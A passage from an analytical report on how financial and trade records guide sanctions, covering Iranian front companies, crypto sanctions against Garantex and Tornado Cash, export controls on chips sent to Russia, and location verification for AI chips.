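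The totals show little evidence of a collapse in volume. The November 2026 analysis found $14.7 billion of potential shadow banking over 20 months, or about $735 million a month, compared with $750 million a month in 2024. FinCEN still saw signs that the volume might have fallen, and thought partial disruption could be the reason. The monthly figures are only a rough guide, because banks may have become better at spotting these payments or may not yet have reported the latest ones.

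In 2024, twelve years after SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, Iran still had a way into the dollar system, as the $9 billion that passed through American accounts shows. This doesn't show that American banks knowingly helped, and ynet's *איראן חוגגת בבנקים האמריקניים בזמן שטראמפ מאיים עליה במכת מחץ כלכלית* notes that officials in Washington make the same point. A bank that checks names against OFAC's list will not stop a front company that OFAC hasn't discovered, and a suspicious activity report often reaches FinCEN after the money has gone.

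Oil exports are a broader test, and for most of this period they rose, though the Treasury wanted them to fall. The Maritime Executive's *Despite U.S. Sanctions, Iran's Oil Exports Hit Record Levels* reports that Iran exported 2.3 million barrels a day in October 2025, up from 400,000 five years earlier. OFAC had listed the Zarringhalam network four months before that October. Iran had to sell at about 5 to 10 per cent below the benchmark price, however. On monthly revenue of roughly $4 billion, the discount would have cost it about $200 million to $450 million a month, though the listings of front companies can account for only part of that.

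Iran's oil exports then collapsed in 2026, after the US Navy began stopping ships travelling to and from Iranian ports on 13 April. Gulf News' *Iran oil exports collapse* cites estimates by the analytics firm Vortexa that exports fell from nearly 1.9 million barrels a day in March to 209,000 in May. By mid-September Vortexa could see no crude leaving by sea, according to Shafaq News' *Vortexa*. The firm's head of maritime risk said the blockade had done what years of sanctions could not. Tankers can hide their positions, so some oil may have escaped notice, but the timing suggests that the blockade caused the collapse, rather than any use of bank records. If shadow banking did shrink in 2026, one likely reason is that Iran had less oil money to move.

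## Cryptocurrency sanctions: a public ledger with few places to block payments

FinCEN could see Iran's front companies only when a bank reported their payments. Bitcoin and Ethereum record every payment on a blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of computers copy and update. Anyone can read it, so governments don't need a subpoena. But no company runs Bitcoin, so governments have nobody they can order to refuse a payment. Cryptocurrency therefore helps show how much surveillance achieves when governments can block payments in only a few places.

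### Working out who owns an address

The ledger shows no names, only addresses, which are strings of letters and digits that work like account numbers. Anyone can create new addresses for free, so one person may have thousands. Analysts use payment patterns to infer which addresses have the same owner, a method called address clustering.

Analysts group Bitcoin addresses that probably belong to the same owner. If a single payment draws on three addresses, the payer probably controls all three, because spending from an address requires its private key, a kind of password. Analysts also look for the address that receives the change, since Bitcoin software spends a received sum whole, like a banknote, and usually sends the remainder to a new address that the payer controls. Once an analyst learns who owns one address in a group, for example by making a small deposit at an exchange, the name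 applies to the rest.

Both inferences can fail. Some privacy software combines strangers' payments into one transaction, which makes the strangers look like one person. A single false link merges two whole clusters, so even a low error rate can do a lot of damage. In 2013 Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues estimated that their refined method for spotting change was wrong well under 1 per cent of the time. The method still put the drug market Silk Road, the exchange Mt. Gox and several other services into one giant cluster, so they had to refine it further.

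The commercial software that investigators now use has no agreed error rate. In the American prosecution of the operator of Bitcoin Fog, a laundering service, the judge admitted analysis from the analytics firm Chainalysis, although a witness from the firm said she knew of no scientific evidence on how accurate its software was.

Most addresses also have no public label. Zola, Medina and Orduna (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Sanctions in the Crypto Ecosystem*, gathered 38 million labelled Bitcoin addresses from sources that researchers often use, or 2.9 per cent of the 1.3 billion then in existence. Firms like Chainalysis presumably have many more labels, but they don't publish them all.

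### What happened to 43 listed Bitcoin users

OFAC has included cryptocurrency addresses on its sanctions list since 2018. Zola and colleagues studied 43 listed people and companies, with 387 Bitcoin addresses between them. They compared payments before each listing with payments in the next 7 days, the next 30 days, and the whole period up to 11 February 2024.

Seven of the 43 moved money within a week of being listed. Over the whole period, 21 stopped receiving bitcoin and 25 stopped sending it, so the study concludes that sanctions worked on about half. The effect appears larger when measured in dollars. Addresses of those listed for hacking and similar offences handled about $8.3 billion before the listings and $3 million afterwards. For those listed over drugs, the amount fell from $120 million to $8 million.

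Neither result measures deterrence well. The earlier amounts cover an address's whole history, while the later ones may cover only a few months. Six of the ten drug-related targets were added to the list in October 2023. If the $120 million had built up over five years and most of the $8 million came after that October, the monthly amount would hardly have changed. Payments received are also weak evidence of defiance, since anyone can send bitcoin to a listed address without the owner's consent.

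The study acknowledges a bigger limitation. It follows only the addresses on OFAC's list and does no clustering, so a trafficker who abandons a listed address and opens another would count as a success for the sanctions.

Of the addresses that dealt directly with the listed ones, 340 had labels, and 331 of those belonged to exchanges. Zola and colleagues conclude that sanctioned users preferred to cash out at an exchange than to use a laundering service. That may be right, but more than 90 per cent of the addresses had no label, and exchanges are among the easiest owners to identify.

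### Exchanges and stablecoin issuers

A hacker with $10 million in stolen bitcoin can keep moving it between his own addresses, though anyone can see the transfers. To buy a flat with it, he usually has to convert it to ordinary money, most obviously at an exchange. An exchange that follows the rules checks its customers' identities and can refuse their deposits, so it can both identify who is behind an address and stop the payment.

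Companies that issue stablecoins can act more directly. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer aims to keep it at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The two biggest are USDT, issued by Tether, and USDC, issued by Circle. Both companies built a function into their tokens that lets them freeze the balance at any address, so the owner can't move it. The function works whether or not OFAC has listed the owner.

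*StableAML* (2026), a study of software for detecting money laundering, cites estimates that issuers have frozen more than $4 billion in USDT and more than $1 billion in USDC. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*, count over $1.5 billion in the two tokens up to August 2025. Their count covers only Ethereum, which probably explains much of the difference, because a lot of USDT circulates on another blockchain, Tron. In January 2026 Tether froze $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company, its largest freeze up to then according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026).

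The issuer freezes an address by sending an ordinary transaction, and the operators who assemble each batch of transactions can choose the sequence in which they take effect. A target who sees the freeze coming can therefore offer them a higher fee to put his own transfer first. Wu and colleagues found that at least 7.3 per cent of the sanctioned USDT addresses and 18.7 per cent of the USDC ones were already empty when the freeze took effect. Some of the owners had probably moved their money earlier for other reasons, but in some cases the owner's transfer took effect before the freeze even though the issuer had sent the freeze first.

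Issuers can also freeze the wrong people's funds. Wu and colleagues excluded addresses that an issuer later unfroze, which they say typically include false positives, so their figures can't be used to estimate how often issuers make mistakes.

### Garantex after the 2022 listing

Garantex was an exchange where customers could swap rubles for cryptocurrency. Its founders registered it in Estonia in 2019 but ran it mostly from Moscow. It lost its Estonian licence in February 2022, after regulators linked it to wallets used for crime. OFAC sanctioned it on 5 April.

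The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russia-Based Hydra, World’s Largest Darknet Market* cites an analysis of known transactions at the cryptocurrency exchange Garantex. The analysis tied more than $100 million to criminals and illegal online markets, including nearly $6 million from the ransomware gang Conti and about $2.6 million from Hydra, a Russian drug market. This is good evidence that officials used payment records to build the case, though it doesn't show that the records first led them to Garantex. Estonia had been investigating the exchange and had coordinated closely with the Treasury. OFAC listed Garantex for operating in Russia's financial sector, which it plainly did, and this was a much simpler legal ground than money laundering.

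Garantex stayed open for almost three years after the listing. American prosecutors say it processed at least $96 billion from April 2019, but that total includes three years before the listing. The analytics firm Elliptic put the amount after the listing at more than $60 billion. CryptoPotato's *Garantex Successor Grinex Collapses Days After Coordinated Wallet Exploit* gives over $100 billion for the same period, which is hard to reconcile with the prosecutors' total.

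The listing barred Americans from dealing with Garantex, but its customers could keep using it as long as they found other people to trade with. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025) of two Garantex administrators, Aleksej Besciokov and Aleksandr Mira Serda, alleges that from early 2023 Garantex moved its USDT to new addresses every day. An American exchange that had blocked an old address would still accept payments from the new one. Garantex also posted a video advising customers to route transfers through third parties. In December 2023 one of its administrators told customers that Tether blocked only wallets on OFAC's list, and that adding wallets to it was "a slow bureaucratic process".

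So public records were of limited use to an exchange that needed to identify a payment's sender within hours. Investigators could link the addresses, but only after the money had moved.

Garantex may still have lost some American business because of the listing. According to the indictment, one American exchange handled 16,600 bitcoin transactions with Garantex between March 2019 and March 2024, about 3,700 of them after the listing. That is roughly 350 a month before the listing and 160 a month after. Another American exchange unwittingly handled more than $83 million for Garantex in the two years after the listing, a tiny share of Garantex's business.

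Garantex had surveillance tools of its own and largely ignored the results. Before the listing, an analytics company gave about 15,000 incoming deposits the highest risk score, and Garantex accepted 98 per cent of them. It also let people open accounts under names like "hacker" and "taliban". These are allegations, and the case against Besciokov will never reach a verdict because he died in Indian custody in August 2025.

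### The 2025 freeze and the move to Grinex

On 6 March 2025 American agents seized Garantex's web domains, and German and Finnish police seized its servers. Garantex suspended its services the same day. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Garantex Cryptocurrency Exchange Disrupted in International Operation* says American authorities also froze more than $26 million, and acknowledges help from Tether and Elliptic.

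The authorities had also obtained earlier copies of the servers, including customer and accounting databases. These could show who held each account and what they did inside the exchange, which the blockchain does not record. For example, if one customer sold USDT to another, Garantex could just change their balances in its own books.

The operation shut Garantex down in a day, after the listing had failed to do so in three years. If Garantex handled about $60 billion in the 35 months after its listing, the $26 million frozen was only roughly half a day's business. The freeze could still have hurt, because an exchange needs money on hand to pay customers who want to withdraw. But Garantex lost its website and servers at the same time, so we can't tell how much damage the freeze would have done by itself.

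Grinex replaced Garantex quickly because most of the rebuilding had happened before the seizure. Garantex's operators seem to have prepared for a shutdown. Grinex was set up in Kyrgyzstan in December 2024, and early in 2025 Garantex's wallets began moving funds into A7A5, a ruble-pegged token issued by the Kyrgyz company Old Vector. After the seizure, Telegram channels connected to Garantex directed its customers to Grinex, where they received A7A5 credits equal to their frozen balances.

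A7A5 also let users avoid Tether, which will freeze tokens to help American investigators. Old Vector, which issues A7A5, has little reason to do the same, and the token is backed by deposits at a Russian bank already under sanctions. The Hacker News (2025) cites a Chainalysis estimate that A7A5 had processed over $51 billion by the end of July 2025. Like FinCEN's total for Iran's front companies, that figure may include the same money several times.

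OFAC responded on 14 August 2025 by listing Grinex and several executives and affiliated companies, including Old Vector. It also listed Garantex again, this time under an order on cybercrime, as Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America* records. Listing Garantex on this ground did depend on showing criminal payments. Officials cited more than $100 million in illicit transactions since 2019, the same figure as in 2022, although the government now had Garantex's own books. The Insider's *Sanctioned Russia-linked crypto exchange Grinex says over $10 million stolen in cyberattack* cites journalists' estimate that at least $1.3 billion of the $96 billion, only a little over 1 per cent, was linked to crime. Much of the rest may have been undetected crime, or Russians moving their savings abroad.

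Grinex kept operating for another eight months and then shut down in April 2026, after thieves took more than a billion rubles from its users' accounts. Grinex blamed Western intelligence services. A second platform that analysts had linked to Garantex lost money to the same collection address, so one attacker may have targeted both, but the shared address doesn't show who the attacker was.

Other exchanges had already taken in some of Garantex's customers. The UK sanctioned several of these exchanges in May 2026, including Rapira and Aifory, both registered in Georgia. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, quoted in Ukrinform's *Vlasiuk*, said Rapira had become one of the main destinations for Garantex's users. That October, KuCoin stopped serving anyone in Russia or Belarus, becoming the third major platform to announce such restrictions that month, according to The Moscow Times' *Crypto Exchange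 KuCoin Ends Services for Users in Russia and Belarus* (2026). Refusing a whole country's users requires no blockchain analysis, but it shuts out ordinary Russians along with the launderers.

American authorities have also acted against exchanges and payment firms elsewhere. OFAC listed two large exchanges that it says Iran used, along with the head of a network of front companies. In May 2025 FinCEN used Section 311 against Cambodia's Huione Group, which it accused of laundering at least $4 billion since 2021, including money from online scams and North Korean thefts. The final rule, issued that October, makes it harder for Huione to turn cryptocurrency into dollars in a bank, but it can't stop people from sending Huione cryptocurrency. Huione had already launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised it as safe from freezing.

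### Tornado Cash, which nobody could switch off

Authorities could charge Garantex's administrators and seize its servers. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Its main parts run on the blockchain, where even their developers can't change or delete them.

Suppose a hundred people each deposit one ether, Ethereum's currency, into the same pool, and each gets a secret code. Later, one of them uses a cryptographic proof to show that he has a valid code without revealing which one, and withdraws one ether to a new address. Anyone can see the deposits and the withdrawal, but can tell only that the money belongs to one of the hundred people. The deposits have to be the same size, or the amounts would show whose money was being withdrawn.

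OFAC listed Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022, alleging that it had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019. In *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025) tracked its use on three blockchains and found that the number of transactions fell by more than 90 per cent on each within a month. On Ethereum, Tornado Cash averaged about 3,800 deposits a week before the listing, and its weekly transactions later settled in the low hundreds.

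Being listed did far more damage to Tornado Cash, software that nobody could switch off, than to Garantex, which had an office in Moscow. This is probably because the ledger is public. An American who used Tornado Cash after August 2022 left a permanent record of breaking the law, and an exchange could see that money had passed through it and refuse that money. Many of Garantex's customers were Russians with much less to fear from American law, and Garantex worked to disguise its payments.

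The departures also made the mixer less private for everyone who stayed. If ninety of the hundred depositors leave, a withdrawal must belong to one of the remaining ten, which gives those ten a reason to leave too. Cristodaro and colleagues compare this to a bank run.

Several Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury, including one who had used it to donate to Ukraine without revealing his other transactions. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that OFAC had exceeded its authority. The law lets OFAC block property, and the judges held that software nobody can own or control isn't property. OFAC took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on 21 March 2025.

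Usage hardly recovered. The study's abstract mentions a limited rebound, but its detailed results show none on any of the three blockchains. The data end in June 2025, three months after the delisting, so a slow recovery could have come later.

The number of transactions also doesn't measure how much laundering stopped. A hacker who has already stolen $50 million may care less about breaking sanctions law than someone who wants to keep their salary private. If law-abiding users were quicker to leave, the listing could have cut use by 90 per cent and laundering by much less. The pools for the largest deposits shrank the most, which could mean that big launderers left or that wealthy users who were cautious about the law did.

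## Export controls: choosing which firms lose access to chips and components

A Russian missile factory that loses its microchip supplier has a harder time replacing it than Garantex had replacing its cryptocurrency addresses, which it could create every day for free. Few companies make the best chips, and governments with authority over those companies can cut off the factory's supply without freezing its bank account. But the factory rarely orders in its own name, so officials first have to work out which distributors in Hong Kong or Istanbul are buying for it.

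In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is mainly responsible for choosing which firms lose access to chips and components. It controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Its rules still apply after the goods leave the country, and under the foreign direct product rule they also cover some foreign-made goods. A Hong Kong distributor can therefore break American law by reselling a chip that has never been in the United States.

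### Private letters and the public Entity List

BIS often suspects a foreign firm before it is ready to add that firm to the Entity List. In the meantime, it can warn suppliers privately. Guidance from BIS (2024) sets out the options.

| Tool | What BIS tells the supplier | What the supplier must do |
|---|---|---|
| "Supplier list" letter | These foreign firms may be diverting goods, whether or not you have dealt with them | Look for warning signs and resolve any before selling |
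| Project Guardian request | Watch for this buyer, or for enquiries about this product | Resolve the warning before selling; BIS asks it to refuse or suspend the order and call |
| "Red flag" letter | Your customer may have illegally passed on the type of goods you sold it | Resolve the warning before selling |
| "Is informed" letter | This sale now needs a licence | Apply for the licence |
| Entity List | The name is public and applies to everyone | Apply for a licence if the rules require one |

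Only the last two impose a new licence requirement. But if a company ignores a red flag letter and the sale turns out to be illegal, BIS treats the warning as an aggravating factor when it sets the penalty. Most companies will presumably find it easier to drop the customer. The customer gets no letter and may never learn why its deliveries stopped, much as Lavino's ore supplier stopped dealing with him in 1916 on a British consul's word.

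A BIS letter naming a foreign supplier can be the first step towards putting that supplier on the Entity List. By July 2024, BIS had named nearly 700 foreign suppliers in letters sent that year, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks* (2024). It did not publish the names, and a spokesperson would not say why. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds Over 100 to Entity List, Including Chinese Suppliers* (2024) reported that in August BIS added more than 100 parties to the list, including Chinese suppliers it had already named in letters.

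In 2024 the United States added 263 Chinese and 147 Russian parties to the list, according to the think tank CNAS (2025). Some of the Chinese additions were unrelated to Russia. For example, BIS added 22 parties for trying to get American goods for China's quantum technology.

Shell companies can change their names faster than BIS can list them, so in 2024 it began listing addresses. Its review of that year, *Export Enforcement*, counts 16 addresses in Hong Kong and Turkey that housed hundreds of shell companies, which had diverted more than $130 million in high-priority goods to Russia. A smuggler can't escape the restrictions by registering a new company at the same address, but they also apply to an honest firm that rents a room there. The published figures don't show how many such firms there were.

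### Customs records, bank reports and parts from weapons

The United States, the EU, Japan and the UK agreed on a list of 50 types of goods that Russia seeks for its weapons, such as integrated circuits, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools. Customs records are the most obvious way to see who ships them. In March 2024, BIS began sending "supplier list" letters. BIS says the letters named firms that, according to commercially available datasets, had been diverting these goods to Russia. This is unusually clear evidence that a particular kind of record guided the choice of firms.

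It is weaker evidence for the value of controlling a hub, because anyone could buy the data. BIS also advised exporters to check customers against a website run by the Trade Integrity Project, a UK-based initiative that uses public trade data to list firms that have shipped these goods to Russia.

Russia's own customs data were the best available, but they have got worse. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a Kyiv School of Economics study, explain that Russia no longer publishes its customs totals. Researchers still got records of individual shipments through unofficial channels, but those records have been incomplete since 2023. Analysts now rely on the exports other countries report, and those countries have a reason to hide sales that Washington might punish.

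While the detailed records lasted, they showed how Russia was getting around the controls. Hilgenstock (2025), in *Why Europe Must Develop Extraterritorial Sanctions*, breaks down its imports of high-priority goods in 2023:

- 59.7 per cent were substitutes from Chinese producers.
- 24.9 per cent came from companies based in the countries imposing controls, but made elsewhere, so the goods never entered those countries.
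- 14.2 per cent were made in those countries and reached Russia through a third country.

A letter from BIS is useful mainly against the second and third routes, about 39 per cent of the total, where a Western company can refuse the sale. A Chinese manufacturer selling its own bearings has much less reason to heed it.

Ukrainian investigators take apart the missiles and drones that hit their country and regularly find components from Western companies. Such a part proves that a controlled product ended up in a weapon, which neither a customs record nor a payment can do. But investigators can learn little from it about the route. The manufacturer may be able to trace a batch number to its first distributor, but the chip could have changed hands several times after that.

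A chip found in a weapon may also be old. Russia's imports of the most sensitive chips from the Netherlands rose from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December, apparently because Russia was building a stockpile. A Dutch-supplied chip in a missile fired in 2024 could have been exported legally in 2021.

BIS also has classified sources. Its staff used to check foreign parties on licence applications against intelligence files by hand, but BIS automated these checks in 2024.

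### What the tagged bank reports contributed

On 28 June 2022 FinCEN and BIS issued their first joint alert, which described signs that a customer might be evading the new controls on Russia. The agencies asked banks to put a code in any suspicious activity report about such evasion. Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at BIS, said that week that the code would let his investigators review the reports more quickly (Axelrod (2022), in *BIS’s 2022 Update Conference on Export Controls and Policy*). A second alert followed in May 2023.

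By 12 July 2023, banks and other firms had filed 333 reports with the code, describing almost $1 billion in suspicious activity, according to FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data*. That total includes payments that never went through and reports that amended or continued earlier ones. Some of the transactions dated from 2016, long before the controls.

Payment records can reveal a change of customers that customs data would miss. One American manufacturer of parts for moving fluids received money from Russian buyers until October 2022, when a company in Central Asia began paying it instead. A customs form would have shown an ordinary export to Central Asia, but the manufacturer's bank could see that the new customer had replaced the Russian ones. The bank usually couldn't tell exactly what the manufacturer was selling, however, and the new customer could have been genuine.

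The reports named 1,795 subjects, and 976 of the addresses they gave were American. China and Hong Kong together accounted for 256, Turkey for 49 and the Emirates for 43. So the reports may have been more useful for finding American sellers to investigate than foreign firms to list.

Officials nevertheless say that the reports led to listings. Axelrod said BIS had used them to open investigations and to "designate parties on our Entity List". According to the same FinCEN press release, BIS also uses information from the reports to identify parties in Russia and third countries, "leading to their designation". If "identify" means that BIS did not already know of these firms, this is the closest any agency in these cases has come to saying that bank records revealed a hidden target, rather than just helping to prove a case.

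However, FinCEN gave no names and no number, and both agencies wanted banks to keep sending reports. One of FinCEN's published examples involves the Hong Kong subsidiary of a Chinese firm that was already on the Entity List, so the listing may have prompted the report. The same possibility complicates FinCEN's data on Iran's front companies.

### The December 2023 threat to foreign banks

On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they supported companies already under sanctions for supplying Russia's defence industry (Tandon 2023, *U.S. Starts Targeting Banks That Help Russian War in Ukraine*). Washington no longer had to find every chip distributor itself, because the distributors' own banks now had a reason to look and held the account records.

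Many Turkish banks apparently stopped working with Russian ones within weeks, and at least two big Chinese banks began reviewing their Russian clients, according to The Bell's *Russian banks squeezed as Washington tightens sanctions*. By the spring, many Chinese banks were refusing even yuan payments from Russian firms, according to media reports cited by BOFIT (2024), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies.

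Many banks seem to have responded by avoiding Russians in general instead of checking which payments were for missile parts. bne IntelliNews' *US financial sanctions on Russia are working* reported that many institutions treated any yuan that had passed through the Russian financial system as "dirty". A bank could then refuse a Russian shoe importer's payment as well as a chip buyer's. Payments cleared more slowly and some failed, but the effect on trade volume was still small.

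Small Chinese banks near the border took some of the business, because a bank with no international operations outside Russia has little to lose if the United States cuts it off from the dollar. But these banks had limited capacity, and Hilgenstock considers the order one of the most effective measures against Russia since the invasion. He points out that the threat worked for almost two years without the United States having to penalise a single bank under it.

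The effect on shipments is clearest in India. Risinger and colleagues found that in 2023 India sent Russia $1 million to $10 million a month of one group of high-priority goods, mainly electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras. Shipments rose to $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, second only to China's. Deputy Treasury Secretary Wally Adeyemo had reportedly written to India's banking association in July to warn its members. In September shipments fell to $7 million.

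The timing is consistent with the threat having worked, since goods ordered before the letter could still have arrived in August. Risinger and colleagues think Russian and Indian efforts to balance their trade also played a smaller part. Malaysia's shipments of another group of goods, including bearings and optical parts, fell too, from $20 million in August 2024 to less than $1 million in most months of 2025.

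The Emirates are much harder to assess because they publish no trade data by product. An earlier Kyiv School investigation put their share of Russia's high-priority imports at about 5 per cent in 2023. For Turkey, the best available measure is price. Researchers found that Turkish exporters raised prices on sanctioned goods sold to Russians by 25 to 55 per cent compared with other exports, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*.

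### How far Russia's imports recovered

Russia's imports of high-priority goods fell to well under half their earlier level straight after the invasion. They partly recovered from late 2022, when Chinese suppliers stepped in, but were still below the pre-war level when the second edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) came out. Only machine tools and their components had passed their pre-war level. China's share of the imports had risen from 25–30 per cent before the war to 75–85 per cent. The true recovery was larger than the data show, because figures from the Emirates are missing and China and Hong Kong probably under-reported theirs.

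The biggest fall in trade came in the spring of 2022, when a group of countries stopped selling a whole class of goods to Russia. This took very little surveillance, but officials later needed customs data and bank reports to trace the trade that had moved to middlemen.

The controls also made the goods dearer. Prices of controlled Chinese goods rose by 87 per cent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024 and by 9 per cent for buyers elsewhere, according to a BOFIT study described in The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2026). In the case of ball bearings, Russia spent 76 per cent more in 2024 than in 2021 and received 13 per cent fewer, so the average price roughly doubled:

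$$\frac{1.76}{0.87} \approx 2.02$$

Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that Russia paid China a premium of about 300 per cent in 2025, or four times what China's other customers paid. BOFIT instead measured how much prices had changed since 2021, when Russia was already paying a premium. Some of the gap could also reflect better or more specialised products. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that results like theirs depend heavily on method. They also find that, across all suppliers, Russia's premium over world prices was below 50 per cent for most of the war.

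It is unclear how much of the increase came from the threat to banks. Hilgenstock wrote in 2025 that the order had probably driven up prices dramatically. The later study, which he co-wrote, found no immediate rise in the Chinese premium after December 2023. The premium had doubled earlier that year, when China began selling Russia much larger quantities. A slower effect is still possible, but Russia's growing dependence on one seller could explain the increase on its own.

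A higher price limits a factory less than a shortage does. Suppose a missile needs $2,000 worth of chips at world prices. If Russia has to pay four times as much, the chips cost $8,000, which may be a small part of the missile's total cost. The same markup matters much more for a machine tool worth half a million dollars.

Since 2025 it has been harder to tell how well up-to-date lists would work. *Dropping the Baton*, a Senate Banking Committee report critical of the Trump administration, says the administration abruptly stopped its predecessor's routine updates to sanctions and export controls. If so, Russia's suppliers have had time to set up firms that are not on any list.

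### How investigators find smuggled AI chips

In November 2023 FinCEN and BIS gave banks a second code, for reporting evasion of export controls anywhere in the world, and named advanced semiconductors among the priorities. The main worry was China. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, though it later allowed some models.

Payments feature in several of the prosecutions that followed. In August 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against two people who ran ALX Solutions, a small company in California. ALX had sent chips to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, common stopping points for goods on their way to China. Prosecutors said the freight companies never paid for the chips and that the money came from firms in Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from a single Chinese company. In December 2025 the department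 announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million in Nvidia chips. More than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China had helped fund the scheme.

A mismatch between who receives the goods and who pays for them is good evidence of diversion, but these announcements don't establish that it first drew investigators to either company. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had also tracked goods directly, by hiding devices in some shipments of servers that they thought were likely to end up in China.

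Inspections are easier to fool, because an inspector who counts the boxes in a warehouse may not notice that the chips are gone. Risinger and colleagues mention smugglers who used dummy servers to disguise the movement of American chips to China. Prosecutors in New York made a similar allegation in March 2026, when they charged three people with diverting servers through a company in Southeast Asia. Inspectors are also scarce. BIS completed just over 1,440 checks on foreign buyers in 2024, across all controlled products.

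### Chips that report where they are

A chip could help by proving roughly where it is. A server at a known location sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the reply time $t$ sets a maximum distance:

$$d \le \frac{300 \times t}{2}\ \text{km, with } t \text{ in milliseconds}$$

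If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur in 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometres away and cannot be in Shenzhen. Slowing the reply only makes the chip look further away. To make it look closer, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and put it in another device near the server.

Chips that report their location would let officials detect diversion from where a chip is used, without reconstructing its route from invoices. Officials still would not know who was using the chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia, and the chips would correctly report that they were in Malaysia.

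The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have required this kind of location check on controlled AI chips before export. Sellers would have had to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved somewhere it shouldn't be. The bill as introduced called for a study of further security measures but did not order remote disabling. Bill Foster, a congressman and physicist who co-sponsored it, had proposed going further that month by preventing chips from starting up without the right licence.

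Nvidia objected strongly to anything of this kind. That August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers and hostile governments and damage trust in American technology. He has a point, since anyone who stole the means to trigger it might be able to shut down a hospital's computers as well as a smuggler's. The objection is weaker against a location check, which gives an attacker much less to exploit.

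China's government objected to both. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. If foreign buyers don't believe that denial, they may buy Chinese chips instead, which American officials could not locate or withhold.

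In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its responses. Nvidia says the software can only read information and cannot switch a chip off. Customers choose whether to install it, so a smuggler would leave it out. Even if a law required the check, BIS would have to decide how to treat a chip that never responds, because some banks and laboratories keep their servers off the internet for security.

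## How watching and cutting off help and hinder each other

Location checks on AI chips could drive away some of the buyers that BIS wants to watch. The other cases contain the same tension. Records help officials decide whom to cut off, and each cut-off changes what later records contain. Two powers are complementary when holding both is worth more than the sum of their separate values. Any estimate of complementarity has to count the effects of each power on the other.

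### The cases side by side

| Case | Who could see | Who could deny | Evidence that records shaped the choice | How precise the cut was | How the target responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British blockade, 1914–18 | British censors | Britain, through its navy, coal and cables | Strong: intercepts appear in files on named firms and cargoes | Good when officials had time to investigate; doubtful for the blacklists | Traders hid evidence; one New York bank dropped its German business |
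| SWIFT and terrorist money | US Treasury, for terrorism only | OFAC, through banks | Fairly strong: official claims about identifiable targets | Unknown | Unknown |
| Iranian banks at SWIFT, 2012 | US Treasury, for terrorism only | The EU, through SWIFT | None published | Low by design | Iran bargained to end the ban |
| Banco Delta Asia | Correspondent banks, FinCEN | FinCEN | Weak: most accusations concerned cash | Most deposits probably belonged to uninvolved customers | The bank closed its North Korean accounts; North Korea boycotted talks |
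| Bank of Dandong | Correspondent banks, FinCEN | FinCEN | Strong that records supported the case; unclear that they started it | At least 17% of customer transactions involved suspect companies | Unknown |
| Three Mexican firms | Correspondent banks, FinCEN | FinCEN | Weak: "non-public information" | Disputed | Rivals took over two; the third went into liquidation |
| Iran's front companies | Correspondent banks, FinCEN | OFAC, through banks | Moderate: detailed payments, unclear timing | Narrow, but with no published error rate | Little sign of a lasting fall in payments |
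| Garantex | Anyone, on the public ledger | Exchanges, Tether and, in 2025, police | Strong that records supported the case | Journalists linked just over 1% of its volume to crime | Changed addresses daily, then sent customers to Grinex |
| Tornado Cash | Anyone, though not who withdrew what | OFAC could ban Americans from using it; nobody could switch it off | Not established | Caught lawful users too | Use fell by over 90% |
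| Chip suppliers to Russia | Customs agencies, data sellers, banks | BIS, chip sellers, foreign banks | Strong for private warning letters | Unknown | Russia bought more from China and paid more |

The evidence column partly measures how much governments have published, so a weak entry doesn't mean that officials ignored the records.

Targets recovered fastest when they had lost something easy to replace, such as a company registration or a cryptocurrency address. Banks and weapons factories can't replace what they lose as easily. Tornado Cash is the exception, because its users left even though the software kept running.

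A government can also cut someone off without seeing any records, by copying another government's list. In *Identifying the Hierarchical Influence Structure Behind Smart Sanctions Using Network Analysis* (2019), Hisano, Iyetomi and Mizuno compared about 1,700 lists from 85 countries and international bodies, and counted how often a name on one list had appeared earlier on another. On terrorism lists, names moved almost entirely in one direction, from institutions that tended to list first to those that tended to list later. The dates don't prove copying, since two governments may react separately to the same attack. But if copying is common, whoever watches a hub influences cut-offs far outside its own jurisdiction, and other governments copy its mistakes.

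### Finding the few people a network depends on

Records should help most when a network relies on a few people outsiders have never heard of. Chang, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *Complex Systems of Secrecy*, tested this on the offshore finances of the very rich, using the Panama, Paradise and Pandora Papers leaks. They linked each client to any wealth manager, typically a lawyer or accountant, who had set up an offshore company or trust for that client. The Russian network had 6,311 clients and 510 managers. They built similar networks for mainland China, Hong Kong and the United States.

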